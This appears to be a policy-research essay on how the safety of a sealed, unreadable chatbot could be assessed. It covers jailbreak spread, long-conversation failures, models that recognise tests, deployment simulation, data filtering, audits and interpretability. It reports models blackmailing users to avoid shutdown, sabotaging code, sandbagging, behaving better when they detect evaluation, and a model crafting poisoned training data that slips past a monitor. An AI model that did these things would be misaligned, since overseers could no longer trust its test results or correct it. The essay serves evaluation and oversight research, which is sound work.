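An estimate of the effort needed to break a system applies only to the first person who breaks it. Anyone who receives a working jailbreak needs only the time to copy it. Once a jailbreak spreads, clean test runs also stop being a reliable guide to the failure rate, because failures are no longer independent. Suppose 3 million clean tests indicate that a chatbot will fail at most about 10 times a day. If 500 people a day start using the same jailbreak, there may be 510 failures a day, even though the model and its filters haven't changed since testing.

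The effect on the weapons example is just as large. Suppose ten people try each year, and each has a 5 percent chance of success if they persist long enough. With filters strong enough to make up for the missing bans, an attack on the sealed service takes 120 days. Only one of the ten would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year. A jailbreak that defeats the filters cuts the work back to 30 days. If six of the ten would persist for that long, the expected number rises to 0.30.

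The harm from a jailbreak depends on how soon the provider finds out about it. A jailbreak adds about 0.02 expected successes if it circulates for a month before the provider fixes it, and 0.25 if it circulates for a year. On a sealed service without anonymous counters, people could share a jailbreak in a private group for a year without any change appearing in the provider's records.

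## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to private use

Any forecast of a chatbot's failures assumes that people will use it much as the testers did. Users of a private mode may bring different problems to it and talk for longer than any test conversation lasted. The model may also detect the tests and behave better in them than with real users.

### Who uses a private mode, and for what

Suppose a provider runs one chatbot in a readable mode and a sealed mode, which together handle 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them risky. The sealed mode has 5 percent of all conversations but 30 percent of the risky ones. That makes 30 risky conversations among 500,000, or 6 in 100,000, which is six times the average. The readable mode has the other 70 among 9.5 million, or about 0.74 in 100,000. If the provider used the readable mode's rate to estimate the sealed mode's, the estimate would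 be about eight times too low. The error is greater than six times because the concentration of risky conversations in the sealed mode also leaves the readable mode's rate below the average.

| Share of risky conversations in the sealed mode | Sealed base rate compared with the average | Sealed base rate compared with the readable mode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The same | The same |
| 15% | 3 times | 3.4 times |
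| 30% | 6 times | 8.1 times |
| 60% | 12 times | 28.5 times |

Meta can't tell which row applies to Incognito Chat. The nearest evidence comes from web browsers' private modes. Habib, Colnago and colleagues (2018), in *Away From Prying Eyes*, analysed three years of browsing by 451 people who had let researchers install monitoring software on their home computers. Participants used private windows in only 4 percent of 167,128 browsing sessions. But 16 percent of the searches in private windows were on sensitive subjects, compared with 2 percent in normal windows. Health searches made up 3 percent of searches in private windows and 0.4 percent in normal ones.

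That eightfold difference happens to match the 30 percent row but only weakly supports it. Most of the sensitive searches were for adult content, which is not the kind of risk at issue here. Health websites made up about the same share of the sites visited in both modes, and people most often used private windows to log in to a service. A browser's private mode mainly hides activity from other people who use the computer, whereas Incognito Chat hides it from the company.

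Many people already discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots whose providers can read the conversations. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47 percent of the ChatGPT users it surveyed had asked about health and 26.7 percent had used it for mental-health support, despite clear reservations about privacy. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people's average intention to use a health chatbot was nearly the same for highly sensitive topics (2.75) as for less sensitive ones (2.83).

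The people who hold back are harder to study because they leave no readable conversations. Will Cathcart of WhatsApp said they want answers but feel uncomfortable giving the company personal information, according to the BBC, as cited in eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants valued chatbots as a refuge from other people's judgement, while one feared that the government might use a chatbot to track transgender people.

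People could also move quickly to chatbots whose conversations no one else can read. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from people such as friends or doctors. Only 25 percent of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy, so it has an interest in these results. Still, one well-publicised court case might well lead many people to switch to unreadable chatbots when they discuss their secrets.

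A provider can avoid part of this problem by claiming a separate failure rate for each topic, since that rate doesn't depend on how often the topic comes up. But it still doesn't account for differences between how people discuss a topic in tests and in private. For example, someone may describe a suicide plan more frankly when no one else can read the conversation, and the model may handle the frank version worse.

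### Longer conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the month the Raines sued, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic has reported similar difficulties, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).

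Most multi-turn tests use prewritten dialogues of about three to ten turns, which are too short to detect this. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes much longer tests in which the user keeps pressing the model. Safety fell as the conversations grew longer, to as low as 15 percent in the longest. A model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict its later behaviour. Most users don't press a chatbot so hard, so the 15 percent figure probably overstates the danger to them, although someone in a crisis may press hard without intending an attack.

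Evidence from real users is scarcer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports 69 messages in participants' chat logs that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent, or about seven. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because the logs come from conversations in which people's delusions had grown, but the cases show that chatbots sometimes encourage or facilitate self-harm outside the laboratory.

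Conversations involving delusions can go wrong even if no single reply looks harmful. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, and that the system could reduce the increase by adjusting its replies as warning signs appeared. A sealed service could check for such signs inside the TEE. *DelusionEval* (2026) scores chatbots turn by turn. In its examples, GPT-5.4 checks on a distressed user's safety in its first reply, while Grok 4 facilitates self-harm at turn 8 of one conversation and violence at turn 13 of another. These examples don't show how often either model fails, but a test that graded only the first reply would have missed both of Grok's failures.

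OpenAI's recent tests are closer to what an assessor needs. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests in which simulated users respond to whatever the model writes and graders check every reply. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the score is the share of replies that comply with policy, which can be high even if most long conversations contain a failure. If each reply independently had a 99 percent chance of being acceptable, only 37 percent of 100-reply conversations would contain no failure. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true percentage would be higher, but a provider should also report failures per conversation.

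OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent across a range of mental-health topics. OpenAI also reported over 95 percent reliability in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Because OpenAI deliberately makes these tests difficult, they are better for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will fail in use.

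Incognito Chat keeps nothing from a session after it ends, which gives it some built-in protection against very long conversations. It is therefore less likely to sustain a months-long relationship like the one in *Garcia*.

A model that forgets earlier sessions can also miss signs of danger. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT a "safety context" that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, for now only about self-harm and harm to others. Suppose someone tells Incognito Chat on Monday about wanting to die, and on Tuesday asks how much of a medicine is dangerous. The model would answer the second message without any record of the first. The phone could store a short safety summary and send it to the TEE with each new session, but anyone who searched the phone might find it. Testers should therefore run both long single sessions and series of short ones in which only an earlier session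 reveals the danger.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real conversations. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. It usually recognised the tests by their format, for example when a question read like an exam.

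A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2 percent and 26.8 percent of cases in two groups of alignment tests, which look for deception, cheating and similar behaviour. It did so in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found remarks about being tested in 27.7 percent of GPT-5.5's samples, compared with 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Anthropic similarly withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations, because the model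 had so often recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training can increase the tendency. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes a training run in which the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

OpenAI says that models' recognition of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The most direct way to measure this effect is to suppress the recognition inside the model. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises an experiment in which researchers did this by altering a model's internal calculations. The rate at which the model remarked on being in a test fell from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent. The model had apparently behaved better because it recognised the test, although the alteration could also have disturbed its behaviour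 in other ways.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked software projects that were outside the scope of the exercise. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the exercises would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. The institute does not yet know how much this affected the result.

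Some comparisons still hold up. On simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found 53 percent fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 percent fewer when it left out every task in which either model had mentioned being in a test. That check can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also points out. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic describes attempts to measure this unspoken awareness and to inhibit the model's internal representations of it.

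For a private chatbot, a model's recognition that it is being tested matters most in tests about distress and health, where an actor or a script can sound unlike a person in trouble. It matters less in jailbreak tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* says the developers expect more recognition in those tests, because the model sometimes states that the user is attempting a jailbreak, and they think that stating this may even help it resist. An assessor should ask for the rate of recognition in each test and in real use, since a large gap suggests that the test is artificial, but the provider of a sealed service can supply only the test rates.

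### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests more realistic by reusing conversations that people have already had. OpenAI published an early form of this method in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". Williams and colleagues describe a later version, *deployment simulation*, which works as follows:

1. OpenAI selects recent conversations at random and removes account identifiers and personal details.
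2. It keeps each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discards the rest.
3. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened.

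The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. An audit of simulated replies would also have caught a new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer.

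Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
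| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was almost exactly right. But for self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, the harms most relevant to a private chatbot, OpenAI would have done better to assume that nothing had changed since the previous model. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. The worst forecast, for the calculator trick, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the software used for the simulation and for the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

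The method was much better at keeping models from recognising a test. On all three of the study's measures, GPT-5.2's rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones. A later simulation was less successful at keeping models from voicing awareness of a test. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. Several different models had produced the original work, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

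Deployment simulation only partly covers long conversations. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the test can't show how the new model and a user would influence each other over fifty messages. Preliminary experiments that generated several new turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The method also misses most failures that are too rare to appear in the sample.

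A service that was sealed from the start can't take the first step because it has no stored conversations to select. A provider that sealed an existing service could keep using its old conversations, but they would become less representative each month. OpenAI's own results don't cover private use, because OpenAI excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and analysed only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. No one has yet shown that the method can predict how a model behaves in conversations that people chose to keep private.

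### What a sealed provider can use instead

Public conversations are the easiest substitute to obtain. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, whose contributors agreed in 2023 and 2024 to let researchers publish their chats. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old data, and any provider can use the same method. But the researchers checked these forecasts against ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and people who agree to publish their chats are probably among the least likely to include the secrets that others would take to a sealed service.

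A readable sister product is a better source of test conversations, if the provider has one. Meta could select conversations about health, money and distress from the readable version of Meta AI, subject to users' privacy choices, and replay them with the model it plans to use in Incognito Chat. Meta should test the complete sealed system this way, not just the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of two medical services built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Tests of the model alone could not distinguish them. Incognito Chat's standing instructions might also state that nobody can read the conversation, and testers should check whether that changes the model's answers.

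Replaying readable conversations gives a reasonable estimate of how the sealed system handles each topic. It can't show how often people raise each topic in the sealed mode, or what they write only when they believe no one is watching.

Volunteers could help with both. Habib and colleagues paid their participants $30 to enrol and $10 a month, and recorded private windows as well as normal ones. The recordings were worth collecting because participants' survey answers differed from them. A chatbot provider could likewise pay some users to share their sealed sessions with an independent research group, notifying them clearly each time and letting them withhold any session.

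However, volunteers who know that someone will read their conversations no longer have the privacy that defines the service, and people with the most to hide are unlikely to join. The panel would also be too small to measure a failure rate for rare crises. The 451 browser users produced 6,327 private browsing sessions in about three years. If 1 in 1,000 chatbot sessions involved suicidal thoughts, the same number of sessions would include about six such cases. The panel could still give the provider a rough idea of common topics and session lengths.

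Simulated users can supply as many conversations as the provider can afford, at any length and on any subject, without exposing anyone's secrets, but they are less realistic than real users. One way to measure realism is to show a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and ask it to pick the real one. When OpenAI did this with simulated software tools, the judge at first mistook the simulation for the real continuation only 11.6 percent of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator more information, including the original conversation and code, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

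A sealed provider could run the same comparison between its simulated users and its volunteers. If crisis-line workers or a judging model can easily tell which conversations are real, the tested model probably can too. The provider should then improve the simulations before using the model's failure rate in them as part of a safety case. If the judges can't tell real conversations from simulated ones, the provider has good evidence that its simulated users resemble the volunteers, but they may still differ from people who would never have volunteered.

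## What training records and inspection of the model can show

A chatbot may behave differently in tests and in private, so an assessor will also want to know how the developer made the model and what experts find when they examine it. Auditors can study the training data, the written rules and a copy of the finished model without reading any sealed conversation, because all three are on the developer's computers.

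The value of each piece of evidence depends only on what it would rule out if it were true. If a developer proves that it removed every document about anthrax from a model's training data, the model can't have memorised those documents. It might still find the same facts through a web search, and the proof has no bearing on how the model treats a suicidal user.

### Written rules and measured compliance

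Large developers write down how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models, and both companies use these documents in training. If a developer's rules forbid its model from describing suicide methods, and its records show that it trained the model on that rule, a court can rule out that the developer wanted such descriptions or never thought about them. But the court won't know how often the model breaks the rule.

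Written rules can also count against a developer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Following that rule more closely would have made the chatbots more dangerous, so an assessor has to read the rules before looking at compliance rates.

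Measurement can reveal problems that a model's rules and training records do not, as it did with Claude 4. This was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. Safety training was already in place, but the assessment found that the models were more susceptible to jailbreaks and to harmful standing instructions. It also found "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own takes harmful actions, such as blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic did not know at first what was causing the failures, but it later revised the training and reports substantial improvement.

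Such failures still occur. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. These case studies show that the failures can happen, but not how common they are.

A developer should report compliance separately for each rule. If a model follows each of 50 rules 99.9 percent of the time and a rule about suicide methods only 60 percent of the time, its average compliance across all 51 rules is still 99.1 percent.

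### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. The second stage, a small classifier, selects which of the others to discard. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training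 set. The two-stage version used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training, so a developer would find it hard to argue that filtering takes too much computing.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a biology test in which they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers had to repair the biology test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-choice version. A model could therefore have scored well above chance without any knowledge of biology.

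These results have several limits. The test measures knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The models were also small and weak, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the documents that remained. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Incognito Chat can search the web, so a filtered model there could look up some of what it never learned. This is less of a concern because a person could usually find the same pages without the chatbot.

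Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams whose models were sometimes easier to attack after toxic or otherwise harmful text was filtered out. O'Brien's group suspects that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a habit such as rudeness or compliance from almost anywhere in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises the related concern that models may acquire behavioural tendencies from the large amount of online discussion about how AI behaves. A developer therefore has no list of documents it could delete to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

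The effect of filtering depends heavily on how much data is removed. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Both OpenAI and the *Deep Ignorance* team could truthfully say that they had filtered biological data, but only the *Deep Ignorance* team's filter made a clear difference.

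In 2025 several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can rule out almost nothing on the basis of an announcement of filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a later project on Anthropic's research blog, confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the model's parameters so that the developer can easily remove it after training. This could let a developer keep useful medical documents that filtering would remove along with the dangerous ones, but the developer would need to run the same tests to show that the knowledge was gone.

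### Screening the training examples

Developers also screen the examples they use to fine-tune a model, or train it further after the main training. Screening is important because fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

An accurate screening log would rule out openly harmful examples. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether screening also stops subtler ones. They asked a Claude model for training examples that would misalign a small research model. The examples also had to get past a monitor resembling the ones in Anthropic's production systems. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction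 and role-play.

The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker might not have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the experiment shows that training data can make a model misaligned even when the screening log is clean.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that a developer could miss by checking each batch of data separately. They trained models on bad examples whose prompts all shared an identifying feature. These models gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, about as often as the untrained model. When clean examples without the feature made up 80 percent of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7 percent on prompts that contained the feature and hardly changed on ordinary prompts.

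The researchers suggest that if every example has both the task and the identifying feature, the data doesn't show which of them goes with the bad behaviour, but adding clean examples of the same task leads the model to connect the behaviour with the feature. The experiment used a fairly small model, but the effect also appeared with several other behaviours and in a simple image classifier.

This result undermines the obvious safeguard of training a trial model on each suspicious batch and seeing what happens. In this experiment, a trial on the bad examples alone would have looked fine. The developer has to test a model trained on the complete mixture, and even then the testers may never use the feature that sets off the behaviour.

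Predicting harm from the data is difficult for other reasons too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most damaging examples differ from model to model, so nobody can certify a dataset as safe for every model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts failures from the data, the target model and the evaluation. Using the method's predictions to edit real training data often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the model's behaviour improved.

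There is also evidence that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data, including the length of the responses. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in length largely explained this result. This sensitivity makes emergent misalignment less alarming as a general threat, but it doesn't help an assessor judge a particular dataset, since a trivial change to the data might alter the outcome.

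### Blind audits

In a blind audit, some researchers plant a flaw in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Blind audits are the best available way to measure how far a clean inspection can be trusted. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025 on a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

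Later audits used a different flaw, different auditors or both. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gave the same model to an AI agent instead of human teams. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made two models secretly underperform, or sandbag, and mixed them with three harmless ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

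| Planted flaw | Auditor and access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% of runs; 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Human team with chat and the model's internals, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same team, now also allowed to train the models, 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |
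| Open sabotage | One researcher with an automated auditor, two hours | 5 of 5 |
| 14 hidden behaviours | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| 14 hidden behaviours | AI agent with the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of runs |

The sandbagging result is worse than it looks, because a team that flagged all five models without examining them would also have got two right. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. The opposing team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

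Taylor and colleagues also trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, and both recovered their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so the method was poor at distinguishing them from the sandbagging ones. But an assessor who wants to know whether a model could help with a weapon needs to measure its full ability more than to find out whether it was sandbagging. A developer claiming that its model is too weak to be dangerous should therefore train it on a few correct answers before testing it.

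The sabotage audit was the most successful. Such audits are useful to Anthropic because it uses existing Claude models to write training data and research code for new ones, so a misaligned model could damage its successors. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for the study, but alone it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the automated auditor's averages and overall summary obscured it. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

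*Beam Model Technical Report* presents automated audits of four behaviours across 16 scenarios as release evidence. All of the model's unauthorised persistence came from one scenario, so an assessor would need that scenario's transcripts to judge how serious the behaviour was. Automated audits are also weak on realism. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised their audits' score for passing as real use from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but a model could still often recognise the test.

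*AuditBench* scored the agent generously, since it could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2 percent.

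Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and suppose the auditors never raise false alarms. If the auditors find 58 percent of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance to 0.042/0.942, or about 4.5 percent. If they find 22.2 percent, it lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. A clean audit means little unless the same auditors have shown what share of planted flaws they can find.

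The results are partly reassuring for a private chatbot. Just by chatting with the models, the agent reliably found two planted behaviours, constant flattery and attempts to make users emotionally attached, because the models displayed them in ordinary conversation. It had much more trouble with flaws that depended on who the user was. One set of models praised everything that Anthropic's researchers wrote but treated other people normally, and the agent rarely noticed until it had a tool that made the models generate users' messages as well as replies. A chatbot that behaves badly only with a certain kind of distressed user could be similarly hard to catch.

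Planted flaws are also an imperfect guide to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make their models easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging might be harder to detect when it is trained in directly than when it arises by accident. Nobody yet knows which of these differences matters more for real models.

### What interpretability can support

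Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Auditors can use probes, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage filter, to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* separates that activity into features that people can often label, such as "AI regulation". Both methods require access to the model's weights or internal calculations. A developer can grant that access as easily for a sealed service as for any other.

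These tools can help auditors decide what to ask about. One model in *AuditBench* was secretly biased against AI regulation, and the agent identified the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI policy, asked about them and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a tool that forced the model to begin its answers with chosen words, which required no access to the internals. Across the whole benchmark, the best tools that worked without such access beat every interpretability tool.

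Interpretability tools can also mislead. Taylor and colleagues' probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model but raised false alarms about harmless models with odd behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to try to make them more honest. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

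The evidence on emergent misalignment is mixed as well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that found "misaligned persona" features inside models. Activity in these features predicted the misbehaviour, and changing that activity controlled it. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. If such features were reliable, a developer could check for them before every release.

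Interpretability can currently support a specific positive claim, such as that a model represents a conversation as a test, but not the claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies. The evidence for a positive claim is stronger if auditors confirm that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour. A probe that finds no deception is useful evidence only if the developer has reported its false alarms and shown that it detects deception in similar conversations with other models known to deceive.

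### When anyone can change the model

Evidence from the design stage is hardest to rely on for open-weight models, because users can remove the classifiers and train the model not to refuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a developer should therefore test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, as well as the version it releases.

Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. Then they trained it to use a web browser for biology problems and, separately, to solve hacking challenges.

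The modified model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests, where it scored one point higher. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored below o3 on the hacking tests and, like the other models, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level either, and the company released gpt-oss.

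These tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate because they estimate what remains after someone has removed the refusals. They still depend on the testers having tried hard enough. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools, and they did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their modified model with unmodified open models from other companies, which understates how dangerous those models could become.

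The argument that gpt-oss was too weak to be dangerous will also be harder to repeat. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. OpenAI began treating a product as highly capable in biology in July 2025. If the same lag holds for biology, open models would have reached that level between January and July 2026. The developer of such a model would then need evidence that attackers cannot easily restore what it removed.

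Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide that evidence, but it mostly makes an attack take more work. Earlier methods changed the model after its main training, and attackers could undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, so a user could remove the protection accidentally.

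Their filtered models lasted much longer, resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text. But that attack took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, and running it longer would add little to the cost. Attackers may find it harder to get good data, since the study's dataset and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

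In 2026 a developer can therefore reasonably claim that recovering a particular kind of knowledge by tampering with its model would take a stated amount of data, computing and skill. This evidence falls far short of showing that nobody can remove the safeguards. Filtering out biology also doesn't protect a suicidal user of a modified copy, because it doesn't change how the model talks to people.

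### Evidence of care and evidence of safety

Suppose developer A has detailed rules, logs of everything it filtered and three audit reports, and its chatbot mishandles 1 in 200 conversations with suicidal users. Developer B has hardly any records, and its chatbot mishandles 1 in 2,000. A has the better defense against a negligence claim, which concerns the developer's conduct. But B's chatbot mishandles these conversations a tenth as often, which matters more to a claim that the product is defective.

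For most records of care, there is a result that would test whether the care worked.

| Record of care | Result that would test it |
|---|---|
| The developer wrote a rule and trained the model on it | How often the complete system breaks that rule |
| It removed documents on a dangerous subject | What the model knows about the subject after someone tries to teach it |
| It screened its fine-tuning data | How a model trained on the whole mixture behaves |
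| It commissioned an audit | How many planted flaws those auditors find, and how many false alarms they raise |
| It trained an open-weight model to refuse | What the model can do once an attacker has removed the refusals |

A regulator that accepted only the left-hand column would encourage paperwork. Accepting only the right-hand column would also be a problem, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test. *Alignment Forecasting* warns that if a developer keeps applying safety training after each failure, the model can overfit to the evaluations that detected the failures and may learn to hide its misalignment. B's rate of 1 in 2,000 is impressive if its engineers had never seen the test conversations, but nearly worthless if they had trained the model on them.

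Only B's training records could settle that question, and B has hardly any. A provider that can't read its model's conversations can't use them later to correct a test result that overstates the model's safety. It should therefore record which tests influenced training and leave at least one set of tests with an outside tester who never shows it to the developer.

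## Proving that the tested system is the one running

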